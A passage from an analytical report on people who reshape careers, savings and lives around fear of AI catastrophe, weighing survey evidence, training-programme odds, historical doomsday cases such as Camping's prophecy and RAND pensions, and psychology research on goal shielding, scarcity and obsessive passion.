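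Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out half of them, and some of those who answered may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey included no question about plans, and no later survey checked whether the effect lasted. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. As a precaution, a newcomer who leaves such an event thinking of giving up a degree could write down an estimate that night and another a month later.

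Effective altruists are a small group even among students. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* estimates that about 7.4% of students could accurately explain the term "effective altruism". *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a sample of effective altruists as lukewarm on putting the long-term future first, based mainly on their responses to the statements that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been good overall and that such causes should be its primary focus. A commenter warned against reading too much into questions about which cause people find "promising", because people might use that word for a small new field while still wanting an established one to come first.

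Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, 15% put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 70% or more. Leaders with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). All the respondents had attended an invitation-only meeting and agreed to have their answers published. A commenter complained that the organisers chose people partly for their views, gave them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser accepted part of the criticism but thought many respondents had made up their minds beforehand.

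Good figures on the mental health and job satisfaction of AI safety researchers are scarce. Even an excellent survey of people now working in the field would miss those who became too unhappy to stay. It would also have to separate the effects of the work from problems people brought with them, as Sotala did.

### What an acceptance rate means for someone who resigns

A training programme's record of where its graduates work covers only people it admitted. For someone thinking of resigning in order to apply, the chance of getting in is more pressing. Acceptance rates vary by programme and year, so suppose, as an invented example, that each of several programmes admits 5% of its applicants.

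Programmes look for similar things, so an applicant rejected by one programme is more likely to be rejected by the next. If each application had an independent 5% chance, ten would give a 40% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but the real chance is lower. Suppose a quarter of applicants have a 17% chance each time and the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, but only about 28% of applicants would get at least one offer from ten applications.

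| Applications | Chance of an offer if everyone has a 5% chance each time | Chance if a quarter have 17% and the rest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% |
| 20 | 64% | 38% |

If an applicant doesn't know which group they belong to, ten rejections lower the chance that they are in the stronger group from 25% to about 5%. Their next application then has about a 2% chance of success.

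If those ten applications take a year, a person who resigns first has a 72% chance of ending the year with no salary and no place. Living costs of $3,000 a month would come to $36,000. Someone who keeps their job can send the same ten applications and lose only some evenings. Full-time study might improve the applications, but even if it doubled every applicant's chance on each application, the chance of an offer from ten would rise only from 28% to 38%. For most people, that gain is not worth a year's pay, which supports Todd's advice to apply before leaving. The odds are much better for someone with strong evidence of being in the better group, such as an encouraging reply from a researcher who has read their work.

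Many applicants may also be training for something other than what the field most needs. When the AI safety leaders chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy and policy were near the top. The question was about resources, so the result doesn't prove that the field has enough good researchers. Still, a programmer who plans to retrain as a technical safety researcher should ask several employers about this first.

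### What records of placements leave out

A programme's reported placement rate depends on which former participants reply. If a programme contacts all of them, half reply, and 80% of those say they work on AI safety, the true share could be anywhere between 40% and 90%. People who left the field have less reason to reply, so the true share is more likely to be below 80% than above it.

A programme's success also depends on which jobs count. One of the AI safety leaders thought most existing fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies, and considered this fine but not enough. People who believe the companies are making catastrophe more likely wouldn't count every such placement as a success.

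Figures on job searches have a similar weakness. If five people find work after an average of four months and another five are still looking after a year, a survey of new employees will show an average search of four months. Someone deciding how much to save before changing careers needs to know about the other five too, but reliable figures that include such people are hard to find.

Changed plans are also easier to count than changed careers. A student may tell an adviser at 80,000 Hours that they intend to work on AI safety, spend a year applying for roles, and then go back to software. That student would be included in a count of intentions but not in a count of people still in the field three years later. Advisers can't learn much about their effect on the world from intentions alone. They also need to know whether the student would have made the same change without them.

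### Whether other causes pay for it

The clearest sign of resources moving between causes is that 80,000 Hours now devotes to AI most of the staff time it once spent on advice about global health or animal welfare.

It is harder to show that workers have moved. Among those who described their own change of direction, Soares came from Google, Coxon from an AI company, Blair from a university degree, and Tsimerman from pure mathematics. Only the medical student had been preparing for work meant mainly to help the sick. If most recruits resemble the first four, AI safety takes more people from technology companies and mathematics departments than from malaria programmes. But people who write about themselves are a poor sample, and nobody appears to have published a count of where the field's workers came from and what they would have done otherwise.

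Some of the AI safety leaders' answers do suggest competition over biosecurity. One wanted the community to give less attention to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it soon. Another listed biosecurity, along with information and nuclear security, among the ways to avoid an AI takeover. Work on pandemics could therefore compete with AI safety for money in the first leader's view, but contribute to AI safety in the second's.

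People who favour the shift reply that the purpose of cause prioritisation is to move effort to the better cause. They argue that a hospital does not wrong patients waiting for minor operations when it sends their surgeons to a serious accident. This reply is sound if the comparison between causes is right, but the better cause may be only slightly better. In the earlier worked example, an AI safety worker did barely more good, after the discounts, than a donor who gave $50,000 a year to GiveWell's charities. Suppose 100 such donors gave up their salaries and donations to work on AI. The charities would lose $5 million a year, enough to save 1,250 people annually at $4,000 each. The expected benefit of the donors' AI work would be only slightly greater than that loss, and a slightly different guess would make it smaller. A researcher with an unusually strong fit for AI safety could do far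 more good by moving than these donors would.

If the AI safety leaders are right that their field is short of talent, the case for moving money into it is weaker than the case for moving people. A donor who switched from malaria nets to AI safety would shift money from charities that can use it straight away to a field that needs it less.

### People who switched and later left

Nobody seems to have counted the people who gave up another path for AI safety and then left the field. This is the most serious gap in the records, because Todd's reassurance that people can return to their old careers depends on what happened to those who tried. They might have gone back to better jobs with new skills, or found that employers distrusted their time away. Either outcome would matter a great deal to a student about to leave university.

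The nearest thing to evidence is one person's impression. A commenter in the discussion of the survey of students' attitudes to effective altruism wrote that most members of university clubs drift out of the movement and into careers with fairly low impact, including many who had taken its in-depth courses. But students lose little by leaving a club, so this is almost no evidence about people who gave up a degree or a profession.

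A training programme could fill part of the gap by contacting all its applicants, including those it rejected, five years after they applied. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would have been much like those who narrowly got one, so comparing the two groups' jobs, incomes and health would show how admission affected their lives far better than a list of successful graduates can.

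## How people behaved when they expected the end before

Many people have expected an earlier catastrophe and lived past it, so researchers can compare what they gave up with what happened. Nobody knows yet how people who have reorganised their lives around AI will be faring in twenty years.

### A prophecy with a date

Harold Camping, who ran the American Christian broadcaster Family Radio, announced that the end of the world would begin on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 straight away and a larger amount, up to $500, about four weeks later, when the date would have passed (*The economics of faith*, 2016). They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also believe that Christ will return but did not accept Camping's date.

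Nearly all of Camping's followers took $5 now, even when they could have had $500 in four weeks instead. The Adventists had the same ordinary reasons to refuse later money, such as being broke or doubting that a stranger would ever pay, but they were generally willing to wait for far less than $500. Leaving impatience aside, someone who prefers $5 now to $500 in four weeks must think there is less than a 1% chance that the later money will be any use to them.

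The economists also wanted to know whether people hold some religious beliefs because believing is rewarding, much as Pascal recommended faith in God because it demanded so little and might bring so much. If so, enough money should make some of them act as though the belief were false. A hundredfold return hardly swayed Camping's followers, so they seem to have meant what they said. The two groups together included only a few dozen people, and followers who would talk to economists may not have been typical. Still, the groups' choices differed so much that chance is an unlikely explanation.

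The same offers would reveal almost nothing about people who fear AI. Someone who sees even odds of catastrophe within ten years, at a constant rate, should put the chance over the next four weeks at about 0.5% and prefer $5.03 then to $5 now. Even Yampolskiy's 99.99%, if it covers a century at a constant rate, implies only a 0.7% chance in any four weeks, so $5.04 would be enough. To detect beliefs like these, an economist would have to offer money decades ahead. For someone who sees even odds of catastrophe each decade, $100 in thirty years is worth $12.50 today, before allowing for impatience.

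For the same reason, Camping's followers are a poor guide to how a person with a high p(doom) should behave. Someone certain that the world will end on Saturday has no reason to save next month's rent, but someone who thinks the danger is spread over decades will almost certainly have to pay it. Mowshowitz similarly argues that it is fair to check whether people act on their beliefs if they say the world is definitely ending very soon, but that much of normal life still makes sense if they say it might end at some unknown time.

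A specific date does at least let believers find out when they are wrong. On 22 May, Camping's followers could see that he had been wrong about the day before. A person who expects AI to kill everyone at some point in the next thirty years has no such date to check, and could go on making sacrifices for most of a working life before they had evidence that they should stop.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

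Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because the weapons existed and there was no set date for a war. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that people who expected a war would save less. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he reported that the perceived threat had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the United States after 1945, though he did not regard his tests as conclusive. He thought the threat might also have affected interest rates, asset prices and how much people invested in their education.

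Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared nineteen mostly rich countries from 1981 to 1984. In countries where an extra 10% of the population thought a world war was likely, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, holding other influences on saving constant.

That effect is suspiciously large. If the extra 10% earn average incomes and no one else changes their behaviour, each of them would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points, and few people save that much. In the savings model described earlier, a person would make a cut that size only if their chance of reaching retirement fell from certainty to about 10%. Thinking a war "likely" hardly implies a chance that low, especially as many people would survive one.

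In countries where more people called war likely, everybody else may also have been slightly more worried, so the whole population saved a little less. Or those countries may have differed in other ways that lowered saving, such as more generous pensions or easier credit. With only nineteen countries, a statistician can adjust for just a few such differences.

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone interviews from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings, as opposed to drawing them down. They also tended to report less favourable changes in saving and to plan to save less relative to their current saving. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for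 many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, but it doesn't establish that fear of war made people save less. People who have failed to save may take comfort in thinking the money would have been useless anyway. Americans also saved a shrinking share of their income through the 1990s, after the fear had receded, when they should have saved more if it had been strongly holding down saving. The booming stock market was probably a large part of the reason, though.

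The studies make it plausible that fear of nuclear war lowered saving somewhat, in the direction the savings model predicts. They don't show that frightened people stopped saving, and they give no reason to think many left their jobs or families to prevent a war.

### The RAND pensions

People who worry about AI sometimes tell a story about the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on American nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s. In Mowshowitz's version, RAND employees generally didn't pay into their pensions because they expected to die before they could draw them.

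The story seems to come from Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to a 2017 magazine profile republished by Bunk as *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn't Get to Leak*, Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues thought they were "working to save the world". He doubted their success so much that he didn't pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. The profile describes this as Ellsberg's own decision and mentions no colleague who did the same. Others may have, but showing that the practice was common would require more memoirs or RAND's payroll records.

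Ellsberg was born in 1931 and died in 2023, so a pension drawn from the age of 65 would have paid him for about 27 years. This shows what a similar decision could cost Nate Soares if he also escapes catastrophe and lives as long. It does not prove that Ellsberg judged the danger badly, since either buying or declining fire insurance can be reasonable even if the house never burns down.

Commonweal's review of Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* describes nuclear strategists in general as scam artists for whom Armageddon was both an obsession and a "meal ticket", and who would have lost comfortable jobs if the threat had gone away. This resembles Guzey's complaint about careers built on existential risk, but it fits Ellsberg badly. He didn't join the pension plan, as he would have if he had thought nuclear war was just a source of government contracts.

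Ellsberg was sincere, but he misjudged the problem. The analysts feared a surprise attack by a large Soviet missile force, but by late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Mecklin (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine*, quotes Ellsberg's admission that he had worked "obsessively, on a wrong problem".

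In the same year, he saw the American military's estimate that its planned strikes would kill some 600 million people, not counting any Americans killed in retaliation. According to Bunk's profile, he had thought the planners had not considered the consequences, and was shocked to learn that they knew. He had been right that civilisation was in danger, but much of the danger came from the plans of the government he was helping.

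Someone who devotes their life to AI safety could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by helping one company beat a rival that is further behind than it looks. Neither a high p(doom) nor longer working hours would prevent this.

### Climate worry and children

People who fear for the future because of climate change are a larger and more recent group. In 2021, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. So at least 17% agreed that humanity is doomed but did not say they were hesitant to have children.

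Some people who are hesitant at 16 about having children will later change their minds, and others would have had none even without the worry. Researchers therefore have to follow the same people for years to find out whether worry affects births. Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood did this with British survey data, and found that people with little commitment to a green lifestyle were more likely to go on to have a child than committed environmentalists.

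That evidence doesn't quite show how fear of the end affects births, because a measure of green habits can't distinguish environmentalists who have fewer children to reduce emissions from those who fear that a child would have a bad life. Environmentalists may also differ from other people in religion or in how much they wanted a family. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for AI, because hardly any surveys have included questions about extinction from AI for long enough.

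### What happened after the flood that never came

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted an apocalyptic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied the group and reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers held to their beliefs more firmly and began to recruit others. For decades, this was psychologists' standard account of what believers do when the world fails to end.

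The book became a famous illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy can relieve the discomfort by admitting the mistake, which is painful, or by finding a reason why the prophecy was right after all. Persuading other people to join makes that reason feel more convincing.

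Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from archival material that almost the opposite happened. Martin recanted, the group dissolved, and its efforts to win converts ended. The members had been recruiting before the prophecy failed, so the researchers could not fairly present this as a response to the failure. Kelly also accuses the researchers, who had joined the group under false pretences, of influencing the events they claimed to observe. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that Kelly used newspapers and magazines from the time, notes by one of the book's authors, and evidence about the members' later lives.

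One reader in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, however, had the impression that Kelly was overselling the gap between the book and what happened, though the reader claimed no expertise and had read neither the book nor the archive. The reader also responded to the suggestion that psychologists who clung to a false account for seventy years would themselves be a good example of cognitive dissonance. Anyone can check whether a flood has come, the reader pointed out, but checking a published study takes a lot of research.

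Until historians settle the dispute, the book is weak support for the claim that failed predictions make believers more fervent. If Kelly is right, the members of this group gave up their belief after events refuted it. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that people worried about AI could never change their minds. But forecasts about AI are more like the psychologists' study than the flood prediction, because people can dispute them for years.

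### Whether the failures of past prophets count against warnings about AI

Critics often argue that every past prediction of human extinction was wrong, so the prediction that AI will cause it is probably wrong too.

Anyone who counts past human extinctions will find zero, however dangerous the world has been, because only survivors can count. People who happened to survive in a very dangerous world would have exactly the same list of failed prophecies as people in a safe one. Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can infer from their own survival, but the length of the list adds no further evidence.

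The list is much more informative about methods of prediction. Camping calculated his date from the Bible, and Martin relied on messages she believed came from beings on another planet. Their failures are good evidence against predicting anything in those ways, but they are weak evidence against a forecast based on how AI systems behave in tests, which could be wrong for quite different reasons. A critic of AI forecasters would do better to check how often their own earlier predictions came true.

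Predictions of disasters that leave survivors are a fairer test. In *Ellsberg on Nuclear War and Ukraine* (2022), Daniel Ellsberg recalled that in the 1940s, 1950s and early 1960s almost nobody he knew expected seventy years to pass without another nuclear attack on people. He added that the world had come "incredibly close" to one. His acquaintances' expectation was wrong, and we can estimate how far they misjudged the risk.

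Suppose one person thought the chance of a nuclear attack was 5% a year and another thought it was 1%. The chance of getting through the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 without an attack is 0.95⁷⁷, or about 2%, on the first view and 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%, on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should by 2022 have been about 96% confident in the second. So the absence of an attack is strong evidence against the 5% estimate, but it barely counts against the 1% estimate, which still implied a more than even chance of an attack over the whole period.

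Too little time has passed for the same method to work on AI. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 6.7% a year, the chance of none in three years is 81%, so the lack of a catastrophe since late 2023 is very weak evidence about whether that view is right. It is even weaker evidence if catastrophe becomes likely only after AI overtakes people.

Earlier believers show that making sacrifices for a belief is poor evidence that the belief is true. Camping's followers turned down $500 and were mistaken. A student should therefore not raise their p(doom) because a researcher they admire has stopped paying into a pension, or lower it because other worried researchers still have one. Mowshowitz warns against concluding that a danger can be ignored just because nobody will stake their life on it happening.

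He has also watched people close to him become too confident about a drastically changed future. He tells readers not to repeat the mistake of an acquaintance, Cate Hall, who now readily admits that her earlier beliefs made little physical sense, and he mentions a report of dozens of similar cases. He thinks these people largely took their confidence from one another, and he asks readers to consider whether they are doing the same. If they are, that is a reason to go back over the arguments alone or with someone outside the circle, though it doesn't show that the arguments are bad.

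### Scientists who took up arms control

Alarm has also led people to do useful work, sometimes after leading them to do something dangerous. Many scientists joined the project to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, the physicist Joseph Rotblat decided that he no longer had a reason to be at the Los Alamos laboratory and asked permission to return to Britain. Very few of his colleagues did the same.

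Rotblat's reason for joining was specific enough that he knew when to stop. Most of the advice to people worried about AI lacks such a reason. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers credit the conferences with helping to prepare the partial test ban of 1963 and later treaties, but governments had many other reasons to sign, so nobody can say how much the scientists lowered the risk.

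Some engineers did equally valuable work that few people noticed. Before the mid-1970s, American nuclear weapons had poor protection against accidents such as fires and plane crashes, and several accidents came close to setting one off. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories worked intensively on the problem from 1968 to 1972. But officials stalled, and weapons that did not meet the 1968 safety standards stayed on high alert until 1990. Anyone who planned for a three-year emergency and burned out would have missed most of the 22 years it took to get the safer designs into use.

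Daniel Ellsberg campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades after leaving RAND. His eldest son, Robert Ellsberg (2026), writes that his father believed even a chance of making a difference justified the personal risk when so much was at stake. Daniel wanted his epitaph to say that he "helped to end" the Vietnam War, but only that he "struggled to prevent" another use of nuclear weapons. He regretted how little progress there had been.

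Rotblat worked on the same danger for even longer without giving up everything else. Throughout his sixteen years as secretary-general of Pugwash, he was also a professor of physics at a London medical school, where he studied how radiation affects living things.

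## Experiments on whether strong concern narrows judgement

In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who said that people worried about AI catastrophe obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts that, around the same time, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss present risks instead. Both complaints rest partly on the psychological claim that attention to one danger leaves less for others. Psychologists and political scientists have tested versions of this claim, but hardly ever on people who have built their lives around AI risk.

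### Reading about extinction

The closest test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

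Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in February and by 0.12 in June, though the June rise could easily be chance. People thought the present harms more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

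In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the reading distracted them from those harms. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and not significant.

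The experiments are good evidence that a few minutes of reading about extinction doesn't make people much less worried about AI's other harms. Whether it makes them care less about malaria or climate change is a separate question. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but the main text of their article doesn't report the answers. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding that the claim about distraction "simply is not true".

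Worrying about one problem also needn't make it harder to worry about another, but time spent on one can't be spent on the other. When 80,000 Hours moved its staff to AI, other causes lost that staff time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

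They did not measure any decisions about participants' own careers, savings or families, and five headlines would be unlikely to change these. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers, who tested messages on 1,063 people, work for organisations that want the public to take part in AI policy. They therefore had a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also a stake in the result.

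Headlines about extinction also remind readers that they will die. An older theory holds that such reminders make people defend their culture's beliefs more fiercely, so fear of AI could harm judgement in this way. But when 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on the theory with 2,220 people, they found almost no effect. In an account for the Center for Open Science, the researchers wrote that the basic effect now needs a convincing demonstration. A later project by 22 laboratories, *Registered Replication Report* (2025), confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. That is a much weaker claim than the theory makes, and it gives no reason to think that those thoughts distort anything.

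### Commitment to one goal

Someone committed to a goal may differ from someone who has only read about it. In *Forgetting all else* (2002), Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski reported six studies of what they called goal shielding. When people had in mind a goal they were committed to, alternative goals came to mind less readily. The strength of this effect depended on their commitment, anxiety and depression, among other things. The shielding helped people reach their goals.

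The effect was stronger when the alternative served the same broader purpose as the main goal, and weaker when the alternative helped with the main goal. If this carries over to careers, someone who works on AI safety in order to do good might push malaria and nuclear war out of mind more than tennis, because work on those problems also does good. A lunchtime run that helps them concentrate would be pushed out even less. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who choose between causes.

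A related experiment suggests how small these effects are. Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, had Dutch students memorise the names of fruits and animals. The students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words, and to press the space bar after three particular fruits, such as peach, melon and mango. On average, they took 698 milliseconds to recognise the other fruits, which they might confuse with their targets, and 668 to recognise the animals, a difference of 30 milliseconds. Students who slowed down more on the other fruits also tended to press the space bar faster. The analysis covered 71 students, and a second experiment recruited 55 more.

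An effect of thirty milliseconds is enough to suggest a mechanism, but it doesn't show that strong concern makes people neglect their families. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the six original studies. Goal shielding is also in some doubt as an explanation, because it depends on the idea that the mind inhibits competing thoughts. Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, argue that psychologists still don't agree on what inhibition is after a century of debate, and that they should stop treating it as a process that explains how people reach their goals.

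People may take in more before they decide than afterwards. In three experiments by Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), people did a computer task while irrelevant words appeared at random. Those in a deliberating frame of mind later recognised more of the words than those who were thinking about how to carry out a decision. Remembering irrelevant words is very different from weighing an argument about AI. Still, a student loses nothing by asking for the best objections before deciding whether to leave university, when they may find it easier to listen.

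### Being short of time

People with short timelines feel short of time, and psychologists have studied how scarcity affects attention. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Anuj Shah (not the Shah of the goal-shielding studies), Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir proposed that scarcity makes people engage more deeply with some problems and neglect others. Participants played games with either a small or a large budget of guesses, shots or seconds. In some versions, players who ran out could borrow from later rounds at high interest.

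A team led by Colin Camerer later repeated the first of the five experiments and did not get the same result. The original researchers then repeated all five with far more players, about 5,300, and published the results as *An exercise in self-replication* (2019). Of the 13 original analyses, nine replicated, two showed a similar but much weaker pattern, and two did not replicate. The table shows five of the 13, where "poor" means players with small budgets and "rich" means players with large ones.

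| Measure | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned per shot, when nobody could borrow | Poor 2.31, rich 1.67 | Poor 2.42, rich 1.91 |
| Shots borrowed, as a share of budget | Poor 24%, rich 2% | Poor 20%, rich 3% |
| Score on a mental task after the game | Poor 45.1, rich 52.9 | Poor 44.1, rich 42.0 |
| Correlation between the poor's aiming time and their later borrowing | 0.34 | −0.01 |
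| Gain in standardised score from seeing later questions early | Poor −0.04, rich 0.67 | Poor 0.01, rich 0.15 |

Scarcity did make players concentrate. In the replication, poor players typically aimed for 3.3 seconds before the first shot of a round, and rich players for 2.5. Poor players also borrowed too much. But players who concentrated harder on the current round didn't borrow more, and the evidence that poor players ignored useful information about later rounds became too weak to rely on. Critics of single-minded focus need evidence of neglect, which is the weakest evidence these experiments provide.

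Shah and colleagues think neglect needs more testing before anyone concludes whether it occurs. They point to an eye-tracking study in which people short of money looked more at information about money and missed other details. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021) covers replications of 20 scarcity studies and reports "some strong successes and other undeniable failures".

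The borrowing result is more useful as a warning. In the replication of the shooting game, poor players scored 0.44 above the average on a standardised scale when they couldn't borrow, and 0.40 below it when they could. A person who expects AGI in three years can likewise borrow from their sleep, savings or friendships, and may accept a greater loss later than they would if they felt less hurried. The comparison fails in one respect, because the players knew that the later rounds would come. Someone who sees a real chance that they won't have those later years has a reason to borrow that the players lacked, as in the savings model described earlier.

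### Two kinds of passion

Studies of people who already work for a cause come closer to the lives this report is about. The psychologist Robert Vallerand and his colleagues (2003) distinguish harmonious passion, in which a person freely chooses an activity they love and fits it in with the rest of their life, from obsessive passion, in which they feel they have to pursue it. An obsessively passionate person's self-esteem or place among friends may depend on the activity, and it conflicts with other things they care about. People can have both kinds to some degree, so researchers score each person on both. The original four studies had more than 900 participants.

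St-Louis, Carbonneau and Vallerand (2016), in *Passion for a cause*, studied passion among volunteers in local emergencies, community projects and humanitarian missions abroad. Among 108 volunteers, those with more harmonious passion were more satisfied with their involvement and no more likely to be injured while volunteering. Those with more obsessive passion had more injuries and were no more satisfied. A second study, of 83 volunteers, found the same pattern and suggested it was because obsessive volunteers neglected themselves.

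The third study followed 77 people through a three-month mission. Harmonious passion beforehand predicted better health and more satisfaction by the end. Obsessive passion predicted more physical symptoms, worse health and more rumination, and rumination was associated with post-traumatic stress. Surveys of people in caring jobs have also linked obsessive passion with burnout.

Obsessive people may harm the cause they promote. Paquette and Vallerand (2026) surveyed three samples of people who promote causes, with 435, 343 and 178 participants. Obsessive passion was associated with using the cause to gain recognition or reach personal goals, and people who did this reported more behaviour that harms an organisation, including theft and misuse of time. Harmonious passion was mostly associated with serving the cause without expecting a reward, and people who did that reported greater wellbeing.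 But the first sample spent an average of only 7.6 hours a week on their causes, so few of them can have resembled someone who has given up a career.

Volunteers in these studies were not assigned to be obsessive, so anxiety could explain part of the result. An anxious person may be more likely both to become obsessed with a cause and to fall ill, as Kaj Sotala suspected of guilt-ridden people who take up AI risk. Following people over three months shows whether the obsession or the illness came first, but doesn't rule out this explanation. Part of the result is also true by definition. If psychologists define obsessive passion partly by conflict with the rest of life, people who score high on it will tend to report such conflict. Vallerand is an author of all of this work, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between rival laboratories would be.

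Happy, well-rested people can also be closed-minded, so good mental health isn't proof of good judgement. A University of Manitoba thesis, *Passionately motivated reasoning*, found that people with more harmonious passion were more sceptical of challenges to their choice of pursuit and more selective about what they read. The thesis suggests that people with obsessive passion may be touchier when someone doubts their ability to succeed, and those with harmonious passion when someone doubts that they chose the right pursuit. If so, a cheerful AI safety researcher who takes weekends off could be especially resistant to the suggestion that AI safety was the wrong career.

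### When one need overrides the others

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has a broader theory that fits single-minded focus almost exactly. People normally have several basic needs, and each need limits what they will do for the others. Someone who wants respect but also safety won't pick a fight to get it. Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues argue in *On the psychology of extremism* (2020) that extremism begins when one need becomes so dominant that the others no longer hold it back. They apply this to extreme diets, extreme sports, infatuation and addiction as well as to political violence. Workaholism is a milder example. *Ambition and extreme behavior* (2023) cites research in which people who reported more workaholism were less satisfied with their families, friends and communities.

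In *The Call of the Wild*, Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz (2021) propose that the same imbalance produces admirable and destructive behaviour, and in *Living on the Edge*, Moskalenko and Kruglanski (2025) write that it can end in "greatness or catastrophe". The theory therefore can't settle whether a particular person is wrong to put AI first, but it does imply that they should watch for when things they would once have refused to do start to seem acceptable. Karnofsky's fear that maximisers will become dishonest is a fear of this kind of change.

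Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues add in *To the Fringe and Back* that few people keep up such an imbalance, because the neglected needs return. It is therefore doubtful that someone who plans to work without rest until AGI arrives can keep to that plan.

Some of the evidence connecting these ideas comes from research on people who support violence, which very few people who fear AI do. *The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession* (Bélanger, 2021) describes a study in which environmentalists watched the faces of oil industry supporters gradually turn into statues or dolls, and pressed a key when a face stopped looking human. Those with a more obsessive commitment pressed it sooner. In other studies, arguments against violence backfired with people prone to obsession, unless those people first had a chance to express their core values.

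Bélanger also reports some success in reducing obsession. People with an obsessive passion, such as exercise, designed a daily routine that added new goals to the passion, like exercising with friends, and followed it for seven days. Two weeks later, they were less obsessed and felt more in control of their lives. Bélanger calls this a proof of concept because the passions weren't ideological.

These lines of research support each other less than they seem to, because the researchers are connected. Kruglanski helped write the original studies of goal shielding, Vallerand co-wrote the 2020 paper on extremism, and Bélanger builds on both and has published with Kruglanski. A sceptic could reasonably ask for the same findings from researchers with no stake in the theory.

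### Telling distortion from concentration

Applying these findings to AI risk requires a lot of extrapolation. The best-controlled experiments lasted minutes and had small stakes, and the participants hadn't chosen the goal. Experimenters can't randomly assign people to spend ten years on AI safety. Short experiments could miss distortions that build up slowly among like-minded colleagues, or exaggerate ones that people would correct after a night's sleep.

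Narrow attention is also often useful. A surgeon does the job properly by not thinking about the patient in the next room, and goal shielding helped people reach their goals. Long hours, abandoned hobbies and unhappiness like that of the people Anna Salamon met therefore don't show that someone's judgement has gone wrong.

How a person treats evidence is more informative. Suppose someone with a p(doom) of 30% is waiting for the results of a safety test on a new model. They think the model has a one-in-four chance of failing, and a failure would raise their estimate to 40%. A pass should then lower it to about 27%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 30%. Someone who would raise their estimate after a failure but keep it at 30% after a pass is not treating the test as evidence. Few people can make these adjustments precisely, but anyone can write down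 beforehand which way each result would move their estimate, and check afterwards whether it did.

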